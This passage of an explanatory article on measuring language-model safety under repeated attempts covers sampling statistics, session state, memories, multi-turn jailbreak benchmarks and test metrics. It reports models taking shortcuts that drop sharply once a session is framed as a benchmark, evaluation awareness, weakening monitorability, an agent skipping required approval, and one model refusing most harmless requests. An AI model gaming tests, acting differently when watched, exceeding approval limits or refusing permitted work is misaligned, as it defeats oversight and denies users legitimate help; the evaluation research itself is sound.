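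Repetition reveals which prompts fail only sometimes. For all four models, fewer prompts had no failures after repeated sampling than after three attempts. Broadwater suggests that estimates settle after about 20 to 50 attempts per prompt. That may be true of an average over prompts, but 50 attempts will often miss a single prompt's rarer failures.

### Which model is worse, and by how much?

Broadwater compared Gemma and GPT-OSS under three definitions of failure, all at temperature zero.

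| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.25 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.37 |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.49 |

The ratio changes so much because the two models fail in different ways. Gemma failed to refuse clearly in 14.1% of its responses but never wrote gibberish. GPT-OSS wrote gibberish in 6.1% of its responses and nearly always refused clearly in the rest. Adding unclear refusals to the definition therefore worsens almost only Gemma's results, while adding gibberish worsens only GPT-OSS's.

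The middle row depends on a strict rule. Broadwater told the judge to count a reply to a harmful request as safe only if it refuses explicitly. A reply that steered the user towards something harmless would therefore fail, though it could pass under OpenAI's safe completion rate. Broadwater checked 100 randomly chosen labels by hand and recommends a further check aimed at this boundary. Until someone does that, the factor of 11 reflects the rule as much as the models. The first row is the best guide for a red team worried about dangerous information, but a company that runs a customer service agent may also care about gibberish.

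### Why higher temperatures did not always raise failures

In a preliminary test of Gemma on a separate set of prompts, Broadwater found that the failure rate rose with temperature, from about 5.5% at 0 to 7.6% at 1.0. In the main experiment, the failure rates of GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen barely changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8, while GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% to 3%.

The formula for two competing openings shows how this can happen. Raising the temperature moves the chance of each opening towards 50%, so failures become more common if the refusing opening is ahead and less common if the harmful one is. For example, if the harmful opening's logit is higher by 2, the model complies in 98% of attempts at T = 0.5, 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. A set of prompts contains both kinds, so the average failure rate can rise or fall. GPT-OSS may be a different case, because most of its failures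 at temperature zero were gibberish. Greedy decoding may have repeatedly produced broken text that random sampling usually avoided, although Broadwater doesn't test this explanation.

This fits Larsen's results. Raising the temperature reliably makes responses more varied, but its effect on the failure rate depends on the model's most probable response, so a tester can't assume that a high temperature gives the worst case.

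### Do larger models give more consistent answers?

Larsen tested only small models and leaves open whether models with 70 billion parameters or more behave the same way. On ordinary questions, larger models seem more consistent. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted a question as consistent if at least nine answers matched. At a temperature of 0.3, one Llama model with 8 billion parameters was consistent on 79% of general-knowledge questions, and a newer Llama model with 70 billion was consistent on 98%. At temperature 1, the figures were 50% and 94%. The larger models' training data may have included some of the questions, which would make their answers look more consistent than they are.

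*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares six sizes of Qwen 3 model, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering changed their answers less when a question was reworded, but their answers still varied a good deal. Because the wording varied, this is only indirect evidence about exact repeats.

Other results point the opposite way. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) had models repeatedly analyse the structure of the same prompts. The larger of two OpenAI models was much less reproducible than the smaller, and a pair of Mistral models showed no significant difference. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) split models' errors into a systematic part, where the model keeps making the same mistake, and a variable part, where its answers differ between attempts. Larger Qwen 3 models had a smaller variable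 share of error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. For several leading models of 2025, the variable share was also higher on questions that took more reasoning, including questions about AI safety.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Hägele and colleagues measure what share of the error is variable, not how often answers change. If a larger model cut its total error from 0.40 to 0.10 and the variable part from 0.10 to 0.05, the variation would halve but its share of the error would double, from 25% to 50%. A larger model could therefore change its answers less often overall and still be unpredictable on the requests it gets wrong. Borderline harmful requests may resemble the hard questions more than the easy ones, but none of these studies tests that.

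### Reasoning models

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied safety decisions in four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. For each prompt they sampled eight reasoning traces, cut each trace at several points, and generated eight final responses from each cut. They scored disagreement among those eight responses as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that were refusals, so the score runs from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. With only the first 20% of the reasoning fixed, this score averaged below 0.2, about what a 95-to-5 split would give.

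So for most prompts, the decision is nearly settled early in the reasoning. The specially selected prompts on which fresh reasoning often reversed the outcome are probably a minority. But the result of Ri and colleagues is not a flip rate for fresh attempts, because fixing the first fifth of a trace removes any variation that arises there. In a further test with 32 attempts per prompt, turning reasoning on left the majority label unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. These majority labels could hide changes in how often rarer failures occur.

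### Repeated requests to leading models

For leading models, the best evidence comes from two tests of biology requests. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent each of 15 clearly harmful prompts to 19 models five times at temperature 0.7. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and four Claude models, refused all 75 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 72 times, so at most three of the 15 prompts were refused on some attempts and not on others. These models look much steadier than those Larsen tested, but the prompts were also more blatant. By the 5% standard, 75 refusals in 75 attempts rule out only average failure rates above about 3.9%.

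Content filtering accounts for some of that steadiness. Every Claude refusal in this test was a content-filter block, so the result describes Anthropic's whole service, not the model alone. Another of the seven models, Kimi K2.6, refused 91.5% of harmless research requests in the main part of the benchmark, and a model that refuses almost everything will be consistent on harmful prompts too.

Large models can also fail to refuse. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts. Each changed its decision on just one of the 15 prompts, so they were about as consistent as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their responses were almost always unsafe.

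*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 prompts that they should refuse, running each prompt ten times per model. All 52 models refused the same ten prompts in at least seven of the ten attempts, but only four prompts were refused by every model every time. That stricter standard requires 520 refusals in a row. Even if every model had just a 1% chance of answering on each attempt, a prompt would pass only about once in 200 tests. The drop from ten prompts to four shows that occasional answers do occur, but it doesn't identify which models gave them.

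Agents' safety decisions also vary between runs. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within what they are authorised to do, scores scenarios in pairs. In a small check with 15 pairs and five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same outcome every time on 80% of pairs and Qwen 3.6 Plus on 93%. Overall scores were steadier than individual outcomes. In a larger check on five open models, a single run's score differed from the five-run average by a mean of only 3.0 percentage points. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes the same effect in refusals under greedy decoding. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of the labels changed from run to run, but changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. A benchmark score that is stable across repeated tests is therefore not evidence that the model treats each request consistently.

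The largest changes appeared when testers repeated a test later. Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models in July 2026, weeks after the first test, with the same prompts and grading. Claude Opus 4.8's refusal rate stayed at 95%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Random sampling can't explain shifts that large across 398 prompts with ten attempts each. Gemini's service had begun to block requests before the model answered, and these blocks made up none of its refusals in the first test and nearly all of them in the second.

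## What changes from one session to another?

Random sampling can make a model refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next, but it can't explain the large shifts in refusal rates that Marshall and colleagues found in three of the four leading models they retested. The services behind those three models had probably changed between the two tests.

The per-attempt failure rate, p, depends on the test conditions. At a given p, chance determines which attempts fail, but a new system prompt or a long conversation can change p itself. If p is 2% under one set of conditions and 30% under another, a tester who splits attempts evenly between them will measure an overall rate of about 16%, which is wrong for both.

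Testers who make only a few attempts can't easily tell chance from a change in conditions. Suppose a model fails on 3 of 100 attempts on Monday and 9 of 100 on Friday. Even if the true failure rate were 6% on both days, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten. If the counts were 30 and 90 out of 1,000, chance would be an implausible explanation, but the tester would still have to find out what had changed.

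### What can differ between sessions

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, normally stay the same from one conversation to the next, so anything it carries over from an earlier session has to reach it as input. Before each response, the application combines the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), any stored memories, the conversation so far, the results of any tool calls and the user's latest message. The model computes its token scores from all of this, so a change in any part can make it more or less likely to open with a refusal rather than compliance.

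Suppose the refusing opening scores 2 higher than the complying one, so that at T = 1 the model starts to comply in 11.9% of attempts. If an earlier reply in the conversation makes the scores equal, the model will start to comply in 50% of attempts. If a stricter system prompt widens the gap to 4, the rate falls to 1.8%.

| Condition | How it acts on the response | Does a new session reset it? |
|---|---|---|
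| Earlier turns | The model continues a text that includes its own past refusals and concessions | Yes |
| Context length | Each instruction competes with more text, and the application may drop or summarise old turns | Mostly |
| Stored memories and user profiles | The application adds facts about the user to the input | No |
| System prompt | The operator's instructions give the model rules and a role | No, and the operator may edit it |
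| Tool results | Web pages, search results and database records enter the input | Partly, because a new call may return something different |
| Files from earlier agent runs | The agent reads notes, code or logs that a previous run left behind | Only if the tester restores the original files |
| Model or filter updates | New weights change the scores, and a new filter can block requests or responses | No |

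A system prompt can have a large effect. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 failed about one-eleventh as often on Anthropic's website as through the API.

Leftover files are easier to overlook. For example, an agent that handles refunds might have to ask a manager before paying out more than $500. On its first run, it asks, gets approval and saves a note that large refunds are approved for this customer. On the second run, it reads the note and pays without asking. The tester sent the same request both times, but the runs got different safety labels because of the saved note.

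Updates to a model or filter can happen without notice, so the date of each attempt is part of its conditions.

### Three kinds of retry

A *fresh retry* begins from the same state as the first attempt, with the same system prompt, an empty conversation, and any memory or files restored to how they were. Only retries of this kind can plausibly be treated as independent, so only for them is the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N a natural starting point.

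A retry in the same conversation comes after everything the user and model have already written. Its failure probability depends on that history, so each attempt needs its own p. Write p_i for the chance that attempt i fails if all the earlier ones were safe. Then

P(at least one failure in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_N).

If p, the chance that the model complies on a given attempt, stays at 1% for ten attempts, the chance that it complies at least once is 9.6%, the same as for fresh retries. If p starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each refusal, that chance is 43%. But if one refusal makes the model refuse every later request, the chance stays at 1% however often the user asks. In principle, p could rise or fall after a refusal. Models tend to continue what they have begun, which favours further refusals, but repeated requests may also make the model more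 likely to comply.

In the third kind of retry, the user opens a new session but the application keeps its memory. The empty chat window can make this look like a fresh retry. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually insert a list of stored facts about the user at the start of each conversation. ChatGPT may add to that list at any turn, and Claude may add to it at the end of a session, so one test attempt can change the conditions for the next.

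Even if the memory never changes, attempts from the same account share it. Suppose half of all accounts hold a memory that raises the failure rate on some request to 20%, and the other half never fail, so the average failure rate is 10%. Ten attempts from ten randomly chosen accounts have a 65% chance of producing at least one failure. Ten attempts from a single randomly chosen account have only a 45% chance, because half the time the tester has picked an account that never fails.

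### A hundred turns of pressure

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured how safety changes when a user keeps pursuing a harmful goal in one conversation. They tested three open models on two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the user. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every response.

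Salmani and Lewis measured conversation length as *depth*, the number of messages from both sides after the opening request. A conversation of depth 11 contains six replies from the tested model, and one of depth 101 contains 51. For the shorter conversations, the tested model and the simulated user each wrote two versions of every message, producing a tree with 2,048 final replies. Salmani and Lewis built ten trees for each model and request. A full tree of depth 101 would be too large to generate, so they sampled 50 conversations for each of 50 seeds, or 2,500 per model and request.

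| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. On the medical request, GPT-OSS lost 44 percentage points over its first six replies and another 18 over the next 45. Testers would have seen most of the decline within six replies but almost none of it from a single reply.

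The first-reply figures are uncertain because they rest on only 20 replies, two from each of ten trees. At the usual 5% significance level, 20 safe replies out of 20 rule out only failure rates above 14%. The 2,048 replies at depth 11 in each tree are not independent, because half of them follow from each of the two first replies. But the safe share fell steeply for all three models and both requests, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall decline.

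The percentages are for replies at a given depth, and conversations continued after an unsafe reply. At depth 101, 72% of GPT-OSS's replies to the medical request were unsafe, so at least 72% of those conversations had included an unsafe reply by then. The actual share is probably higher, since a model can give a harmful answer and later return to refusing.

A bigger worry is that one classifier, Llama Guard 4, produced all the labels. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier version of Llama Guard with human labels on a sample of responses. Among responses that people considered harmless, the classifier flagged 60% of those from a small DeepSeek model but 2.4% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. If Llama Guard 4 raises more false alarms as a conversation becomes more hostile, that would account for part of the decline. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that the surrounding conversation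 may affect the labels, and leave checks by people and other classifiers to later work.

Salmani and Lewis also checked whether the replies got worse because the simulated user became more aggressive. After a depth of about 30 to 40, Llama Guard labelled roughly half or more of the user's messages safe, but the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the model's earlier concessions, or the user's earlier demands, were still affecting its replies. However, a harmless-looking message such as "please continue" can be a harmful request if the conversation has already established what to continue. The researchers therefore don't claim that the accumulated text is the only cause.

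The experiment also doesn't show that length alone makes a model less safe, because the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's own earlier replies all changed together. To separate them, a tester could send the same harmful request after a long harmless conversation and after an equally long hostile one.

Pulipaka and colleagues ran a related check on how models misuse stored memories. They placed 150 of their test questions at the end of longer conversations, some leading up to the question and others on unrelated subjects. In both cases, failure rates stayed close to those for the question alone. Longer conversations therefore don't necessarily make a model behave worse, although length may affect refusals under pressure differently.

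### Stored memories

The main PersistBench experiment tests whether facts from earlier sessions distort later answers, not whether the model refuses harmful requests. Its two kinds of failure are *cross-domain leakage*, where the model brings an irrelevant memory into an answer, and *memory-induced sycophancy*, where it sides with the user's stored beliefs when it should answer objectively.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 leakage questions and 200 sycophancy questions, with an average of ten memories per question. The median model failed on 53% of the leakage questions and about 97% of the sycophancy questions. GPT-5.2 did best on both, with failure rates of 4% for leakage and 59% for sycophancy.

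A question counted as failed if any of three responses failed, so these figures are not per-attempt failure rates. The median model failed 53% of leakage questions by this measure. If every question were equally likely to produce a failure, its per-attempt failure rate would be 22%. If each question either always failed or never did, the rate would be 53%. The actual average is therefore between 22% and 53%. The same reasoning puts the sycophancy rate between roughly 70% and 97%.

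The benchmark is also deliberately hard. An automated search found combinations of memories and questions that made several models fail, and people then checked that these combinations were realistic. The failure rates therefore don't measure how often memory distorts answers in everyday use.

In control tests, Pulipaka and colleagues gave each question another question's memories, and leakage failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Turning memory off also reduced sycophancy substantially. A model can therefore respond quite differently to the same question under the same settings, depending on what the user said in an earlier session.

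Failure rates also depend on how the software selects memories. In one experiment, the application included only memories whose estimated similarity to the question passed a threshold. Raising that threshold from 0% to 60% cut average leakage failures from 50% to zero and sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%. But on questions where memory should have helped, failures rose from 20% to 97% because the application also left out useful memories.

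When a system selects memories based on the wording of a request, rewording the request can change which memories reach the model. A tester comparing two wordings may therefore also be changing the memories without realising it.

Memory could plausibly also affect refusals. For example, a stored note that the user is a nurse might make a model more willing to discuss drug doses. PersistBench doesn't test this, so its failure rates don't indicate how large the effect would be.

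### Are many turns better than many attempts?

A six-turn conversation gives an attacker six responses. If an attack succeeds more often over six turns than with a single prompt, the conversation may have weakened the model's safety behaviour, or the extra chances alone may explain the difference. The 2025 paper *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* found that many-turn attacks were roughly as effective as repeated single-turn ones, which supports the second explanation. Later benchmarks, however, report that extra turns make attacks more successful.

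MultiBreak contains 10,389 scripted attack conversations of two to six turns. Song and colleagues found that these succeeded more often than single-turn attacks on the same harmful goals, and that the advantage grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single-turn attacks did worst, extending the attack to six turns raised success by up to 44.8%.

That comparison favours the conversations in two ways. Song and colleagues built the benchmark from conversations that had already worked on a group of models, while a different generator wrote the single-turn prompts. They also counted a whole conversation as one attempt, so a six-turn attack received six responses and the single-turn attack received one.

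Suppose a six-turn attack succeeds in 40% of conversations and a single prompt succeeds in 10% of attempts. Six independent attempts with the single prompt have a 47% chance of at least one success. The single prompt therefore does slightly better than the six-turn attack for the same number of responses, although the six-turn attack succeeds four times as often when one conversation is compared with one attempt.

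Repeating whole conversations also changes the results a good deal. Song and colleagues tested two older sets of attack conversations, MHJ and RedQueen, on a small DeepSeek model with Llama Guard as the judge. With one try each, 29.3% of the MHJ conversations and 18.5% of the RedQueen ones succeeded. With ten tries, the rates were 60.8% for MHJ and 62.8% for RedQueen, so which set looks more dangerous depends on how many tries the tester allows.

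Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five many-turn attack methods on 159 harmful goals. They first ran each method with its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges with the target model. They then limited every method to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts after a failed conversation. Against GPT-5, Chain of Attack's success rate fell from 81.1% of goals to 45.9%, while Crescendo's barely changed, going from 24.1% to 24.8%.

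The choice of judge mattered even more for some methods. When Zhang and colleagues kept the larger budget but required three judges to agree that an attack had succeeded, Chain of Attack's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 81.1% to 20.8%. With both the smaller budget and the three-judge rule, it dropped from first place to third, while Crescendo rose from last to second. The original ranking had largely reflected how long each method could search and how leniently its judge scored.

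A further experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some support to the resampling view. It compared repeated random runs of one fixed strategy with runs that each used a different, planned strategy. The two approaches eventually reached similar success rates, so random variation alone gave much of the benefit of planned variety. But each run was still a full conversation, and the two methods that did best under the strict rules wrote each message in response to what the model had just said, which simple resampling of one prompt cannot do.

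MT-JailBench compares many-turn attacks with each other, so it can't show whether they work better than repeated single prompts. A fair test would give both methods the same harmful goals, the same total number of model responses and the same opportunity to learn from refusals. The tester would tune both sets of prompts on the target model or tune neither, and the same judge would score both by the same rule. If a harmful reply at any turn counts as a success for the conversation, a harmful reply on any attempt should count as a success for the single prompt.

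Two methods that get the same number of responses may still use different amounts of computation. The model has to process the whole conversation again at each turn, so later turns use more. A tester concerned with an attacker's computing budget could match the total amount of text processed instead, and a different method might then do better.

### Sessions that look like tests

A model may also behave differently if the session looks like a test. In their research for OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) note that models often write that they recognise an evaluation and occasionally change their behaviour in response.

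When that happens, the test partly measures the model's behaviour under suspicion. Let s be the share of sessions in which the model suspects a test, p_s its failure rate in those sessions and p_u its failure rate in the others. The overall failure rate is

s × p_s + (1 − s) × p_u.

If the model suspects a test in 95% of sessions, only about 50 of every 1,000 test attempts give direct information about p_u. If all 50 are safe, the tester can rule out only values of p_u above about 6%. Even this bound assumes that the 50 attempts resemble ordinary use, but they may just be the simplest scenarios in the test.

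Testers can also miss suspicion that a model doesn't express. They often look for it in the model's written reasoning, which may be getting harder to rely on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

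One small experiment suggests how large the effect on behaviour could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude models in an environment that tempts them to cheat on a task. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking shortcuts from 34% to 7%. Claude Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The comparison covers only one environment, and the added line was the one that had looked most revealing in earlier work.

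Hsu and Arnesen compared agents' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use and found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a mistaken idea of what the test was about.

Telling the models only that the session was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective or a wrong one changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions. An agent that misidentifies a safety test as a test of speed, for instance, might ignore a warning that it would follow in real work.

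The two results may be compatible. The line that peralice added identified behaviour as what was being measured, so it may have hinted at the objective. A tester can't use either result to decide which way to correct a failure rate from another test, since a model that treats a prompt as a possible test may do better or worse than it would in ordinary use.

Running more attempts doesn't correct the estimated failure rate if every test session contains the same clue. Suppose a model fails 7% of the time when the session contains a line like peralice's and 34% of the time when it doesn't. A thousand attempts with the line would typically give a 95% confidence interval of about 5.4% to 8.6%. Ten thousand would narrow the interval around 7%, but the model would still fail 34% of the time for users whose sessions don't contain the line.

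## Which number should a repeated test report?

A repeated test produces a grid of safe or unsafe labels, with one row for each input and one column for each attempt. Testers can reduce this grid to a single number in several ways, and two models that score the same on one measure can score very differently on another.

### Two models that fail equally often

Suppose a tester sends ten harmful requests to two models. Model A fails on 5% of attempts at every request. Model B fails on half of its attempts at one request and never fails on the other nine. Both models have a *mean per-attempt failure rate* of 5%, which is the average of the ten values of p.

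*ASR@N* is the share of goals on which at least one of N attempts is a failure. If each request is a separate goal, it is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over the ten requests. For model A, ASR@10 is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Model B will almost certainly fail at least once in ten attempts at its weak request, but it never fails on the other nine, so its ASR@10 is 10%. ASR@100 is 99% for model A and still 10% for model B.

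The *all-N-safe rate* is the share of inputs on which all N attempts are safe. With one input per goal, it equals 100% minus ASR@N. The *flip rate* is the share of inputs that receive both labels within a given number of attempts. The *expected number of attempts to first failure* is 1/p for a single input if the attempts are independent.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per-attempt failure rate | 5% | 5% |
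| ASR@10 | 40% | 10% |
| ASR@100 | 99% | 10% |
| All-10-safe rate | 60% | 90% |
| Flip rate over 2 attempts | 9.5% | 5% |
| Flip rate over 10 attempts | 40% | 10% |
| Expected attempts to first failure | 20 on every request | 2 on one request, no failure on nine |

The flip rate over ten attempts matches ASR@10 here only because neither model has a request on which it always fails. In general, a model's flip rate can fall as the model becomes less safe. If model B failed on every attempt at its weak request, its mean failure rate would double to 10% and its ASR@10 would stay at 10%, but its flip rate would fall to zero.

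### Ordinary use, persistent attackers and consistency

For ordinary use, a repeated test should report the mean failure rate, weighted by how often users send each request. Model A fails 5% of the time whatever the mix. Model B fails on 0.5% of requests if its weak request makes up 1% of the traffic, and on 25% if it makes up half.

A low mean success rate per attempt doesn't show that a model will withstand an attacker who keeps trying. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested a defence that stopped 99.8% of individual attempts on one model but still failed on at least 12 of 100 goals within 100 tries. ASR@N is the better measure for a persistent attacker. However, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that a standard success rate counts an attack that works on its first query the same as one that needs every query it is allowed. The number of attempts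 to first failure captures this difference.

ASR@N also assumes that the attacker wants one particular harmful answer. Model B looks much safer than model A by this measure because nine of the ten requests never work against it. But model B is no safer against an attacker who would accept any of the ten answers and spreads 100 attempts evenly over the requests. The chance of at least one success is then 99.4% against model A and 99.9% against model B.

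Someone who builds a product on the model may care most about consistency. The flip rate directly measures how often decisions change, but it should always appear next to a failure rate. The all-N-safe rate is often more useful because it counts an input only if the model is both safe and consistent on it. If a business runs each of ten tasks ten times a day, a model like A will have no failures that day on about six of the tasks, and a model like B on nine.

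### Why the mean can't give ASR@N

Running each input once and putting the average result into 1 − (1 − p)^N gives the correct ASR@10 for model A, but for model B it gives 40%, four times the true figure.

The shortcut gives the highest possible ASR@N for a given mean, because extra attempts raise ASR@N most when every input has the same failure rate. At the other extreme, every input either always fails or never does, and extra attempts add nothing. A mean of 5% is therefore compatible with any ASR@10 from 5% to 40%. To narrow that range, the tester has to know how failure rates vary across inputs, which requires repeated attempts at the same inputs.

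Real results can be much closer to model B than to model A. When Zhang and colleagues tried one attack on a defended version of Qwen 2.5 7B, it succeeded on 1.77% of individual attempts. If every goal had carried that risk, 100 attempts would have produced at least one success on about 83% of goals. The attack actually succeeded at least once on only 22% of goals, so all the successes came from a minority of goals.

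The spread can also change while the mean stays the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 100 harmful requests to two older Llama models under 49 decoding settings, with 49 responses per request for each setting. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but ASR@49 rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled in the average, but ASR@49 rose because even a small chance per attempt makes at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely.

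In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same point mathematically and find that one attack can overtake another as the number of attempts, N, grows.

### Estimating ASR@N from stored attempts

In a real test, the tester sees only the labels and has to estimate ASR@N from them. Suppose there are M stored attempts at one input, of which c are failures. For any N up to M, the standard estimate is

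1 − C(M − c, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. C(M, N) counts all the possible groups of N stored attempts, and C(M − c, N) counts the groups that contain no failure. (If there are fewer than N safe attempts, there are no such groups and the estimate is 1.) The result is the share of groups with at least one failure.

For example, if 2 of 20 attempts fail (M = 20, c = 2) and N = 5, there are 15,504 possible groups of five attempts. Of these, 8,568 contain no failure, so the estimate is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 0.447. Putting the observed failure rate of 10% into the usual formula instead gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.410.

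The two differ because of what happens to a response after the tester draws it. The standard estimate draws five different responses from the stored 20. The chance that all five are safe is

18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16 = 0.553.

The plug-in calculation raises 18/20 to the fifth power, which gives 0.590. This assumes the tester puts each response back before drawing the next. The tester could then draw the same response more than once, so five draws would contain only about 4.5 different responses on average and would be less likely to include a failure.

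The standard estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is correct on average over many tests, but the plug-in answer can be closer to the truth in a single test. If the true failure rate here is exactly 10%, the true ASR@5 is 0.410, which matches the plug-in answer, while the standard estimate is 0.447. The number of failures in 20 attempts varies from test to test, however. Averaged over every possible count at a true rate of 10%, the plug-in answer is 0.378 and the standard estimate is 0.410.

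*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced this estimator for programming tests, shows that the plug-in answer is consistently too low and that the error shrinks slowly as M grows. Two labs using the plug-in answer could get different values of ASR@5 for the same model just because one had stored more attempts.

The matching estimate for the all-N-safe rate is C(M − c, N) / C(M, N), or 0.553 in the example. The plug-in estimate is higher here, at 0.590, and is also higher on average, so using it makes the model look safer on both measures.

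Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that testers should make these estimates separately for each input and then average them. Suppose a tester tries each of model B's ten requests 20 times and sees ten failures, all on the weak request. Averaging the separate estimates gives the correct ASR@10 of 10%, while pooling all 200 attempts gives about 41%.

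An input with no failures gets an estimate of zero for every N up to M. Its estimated standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty, is also zero, but Milletarì and Kundu warn that the true failure rate may be higher. The estimates also assume fresh retries, where nothing carries over from one attempt to the next, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes.

Testers can also use stored attempts to estimate how many attempts it takes to reach the first failure. If the tester shuffles M attempts, the c failures divide the safe attempts into c + 1 stretches of equal average length. With 18 safe attempts and two failures, the first stretch contains six safe attempts on average, so the first failure comes, on average, at the seventh attempt. Zhang and colleagues use the general formula, (M + 1)/(c + 1).

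This estimate cannot exceed M + 1. For an input with a 1% failure rate, the true average wait is 100 attempts, but a test with 20 attempts would give an average estimate of 19. The median wait that Zhang and colleagues report, like Larsen's figures for retrying, leaves out goals on which the attack never succeeded, so a report needs to give the share of such goals alongside it.

### Pass-at-k and pass-to-the-k

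Researchers who measure AI capabilities use the same arithmetic under different names. *Pass-at-k*, written pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *Pass-to-the-k*, written pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced pass^k because a business needs an agent to succeed every time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. Over three attempts, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 42% chance of succeeding every time.

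A high score on either measure is good in a capability test, but in a safety test its meaning depends on which event the tester counts as a success.

| Event counted as a success | Pass@k becomes | Pass^k becomes |
|---|---|---|
| An unsafe attempt | ASR@N, where high is bad | Share of inputs that fail every time, where high is bad |
| A safe attempt | Share of inputs with at least one safe attempt | All-N-safe rate, where high is good |

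The share of inputs with at least one safe attempt is a very weak measure of safety. Models A and B would both score almost 100% over ten attempts, and a model that failed 90% of the time on every input would still score 65%.

*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) compares this measure with the all-N-safe rate on current models. Its 110 tasks are ordinary office requests that leave room for a harmful mistake. In one, a manager wants to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent has to keep the reason off the company-wide calendar. Each agent tried each task five times, and an attempt counted as safe if the agent did the task without harm or stopped to ask the user.

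GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts for 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 for 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash for 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro for 9.1%. When Li and colleagues counted tasks with at least one safe attempt, DeepSeek ranked above Gemini, with 51.8% to Gemini's 46.4%.

Subtracting one score from the other gives the share of tasks with mixed results, which was 42.7% for DeepSeek and only 22.8% for Gemini. But Gemini was unsafe on all five attempts for 53.6% of tasks, compared with 48.2% for DeepSeek. Gemini was therefore more consistent, but much of that consistency was repeated failure. These scores don't settle which model failed more often per attempt, because Gemini's mean failure rate could be anywhere from 58% to 72% and DeepSeek's from 57% to 82%, depending on how the mixed results were split between safe and unsafe attempts.

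### Consistent outcomes, paths and costs

An agent can reach the same result in different ways on different runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate measures for the consistency of an agent's outcomes, the path it takes and the resources it uses. Each measure goes from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly consistent.

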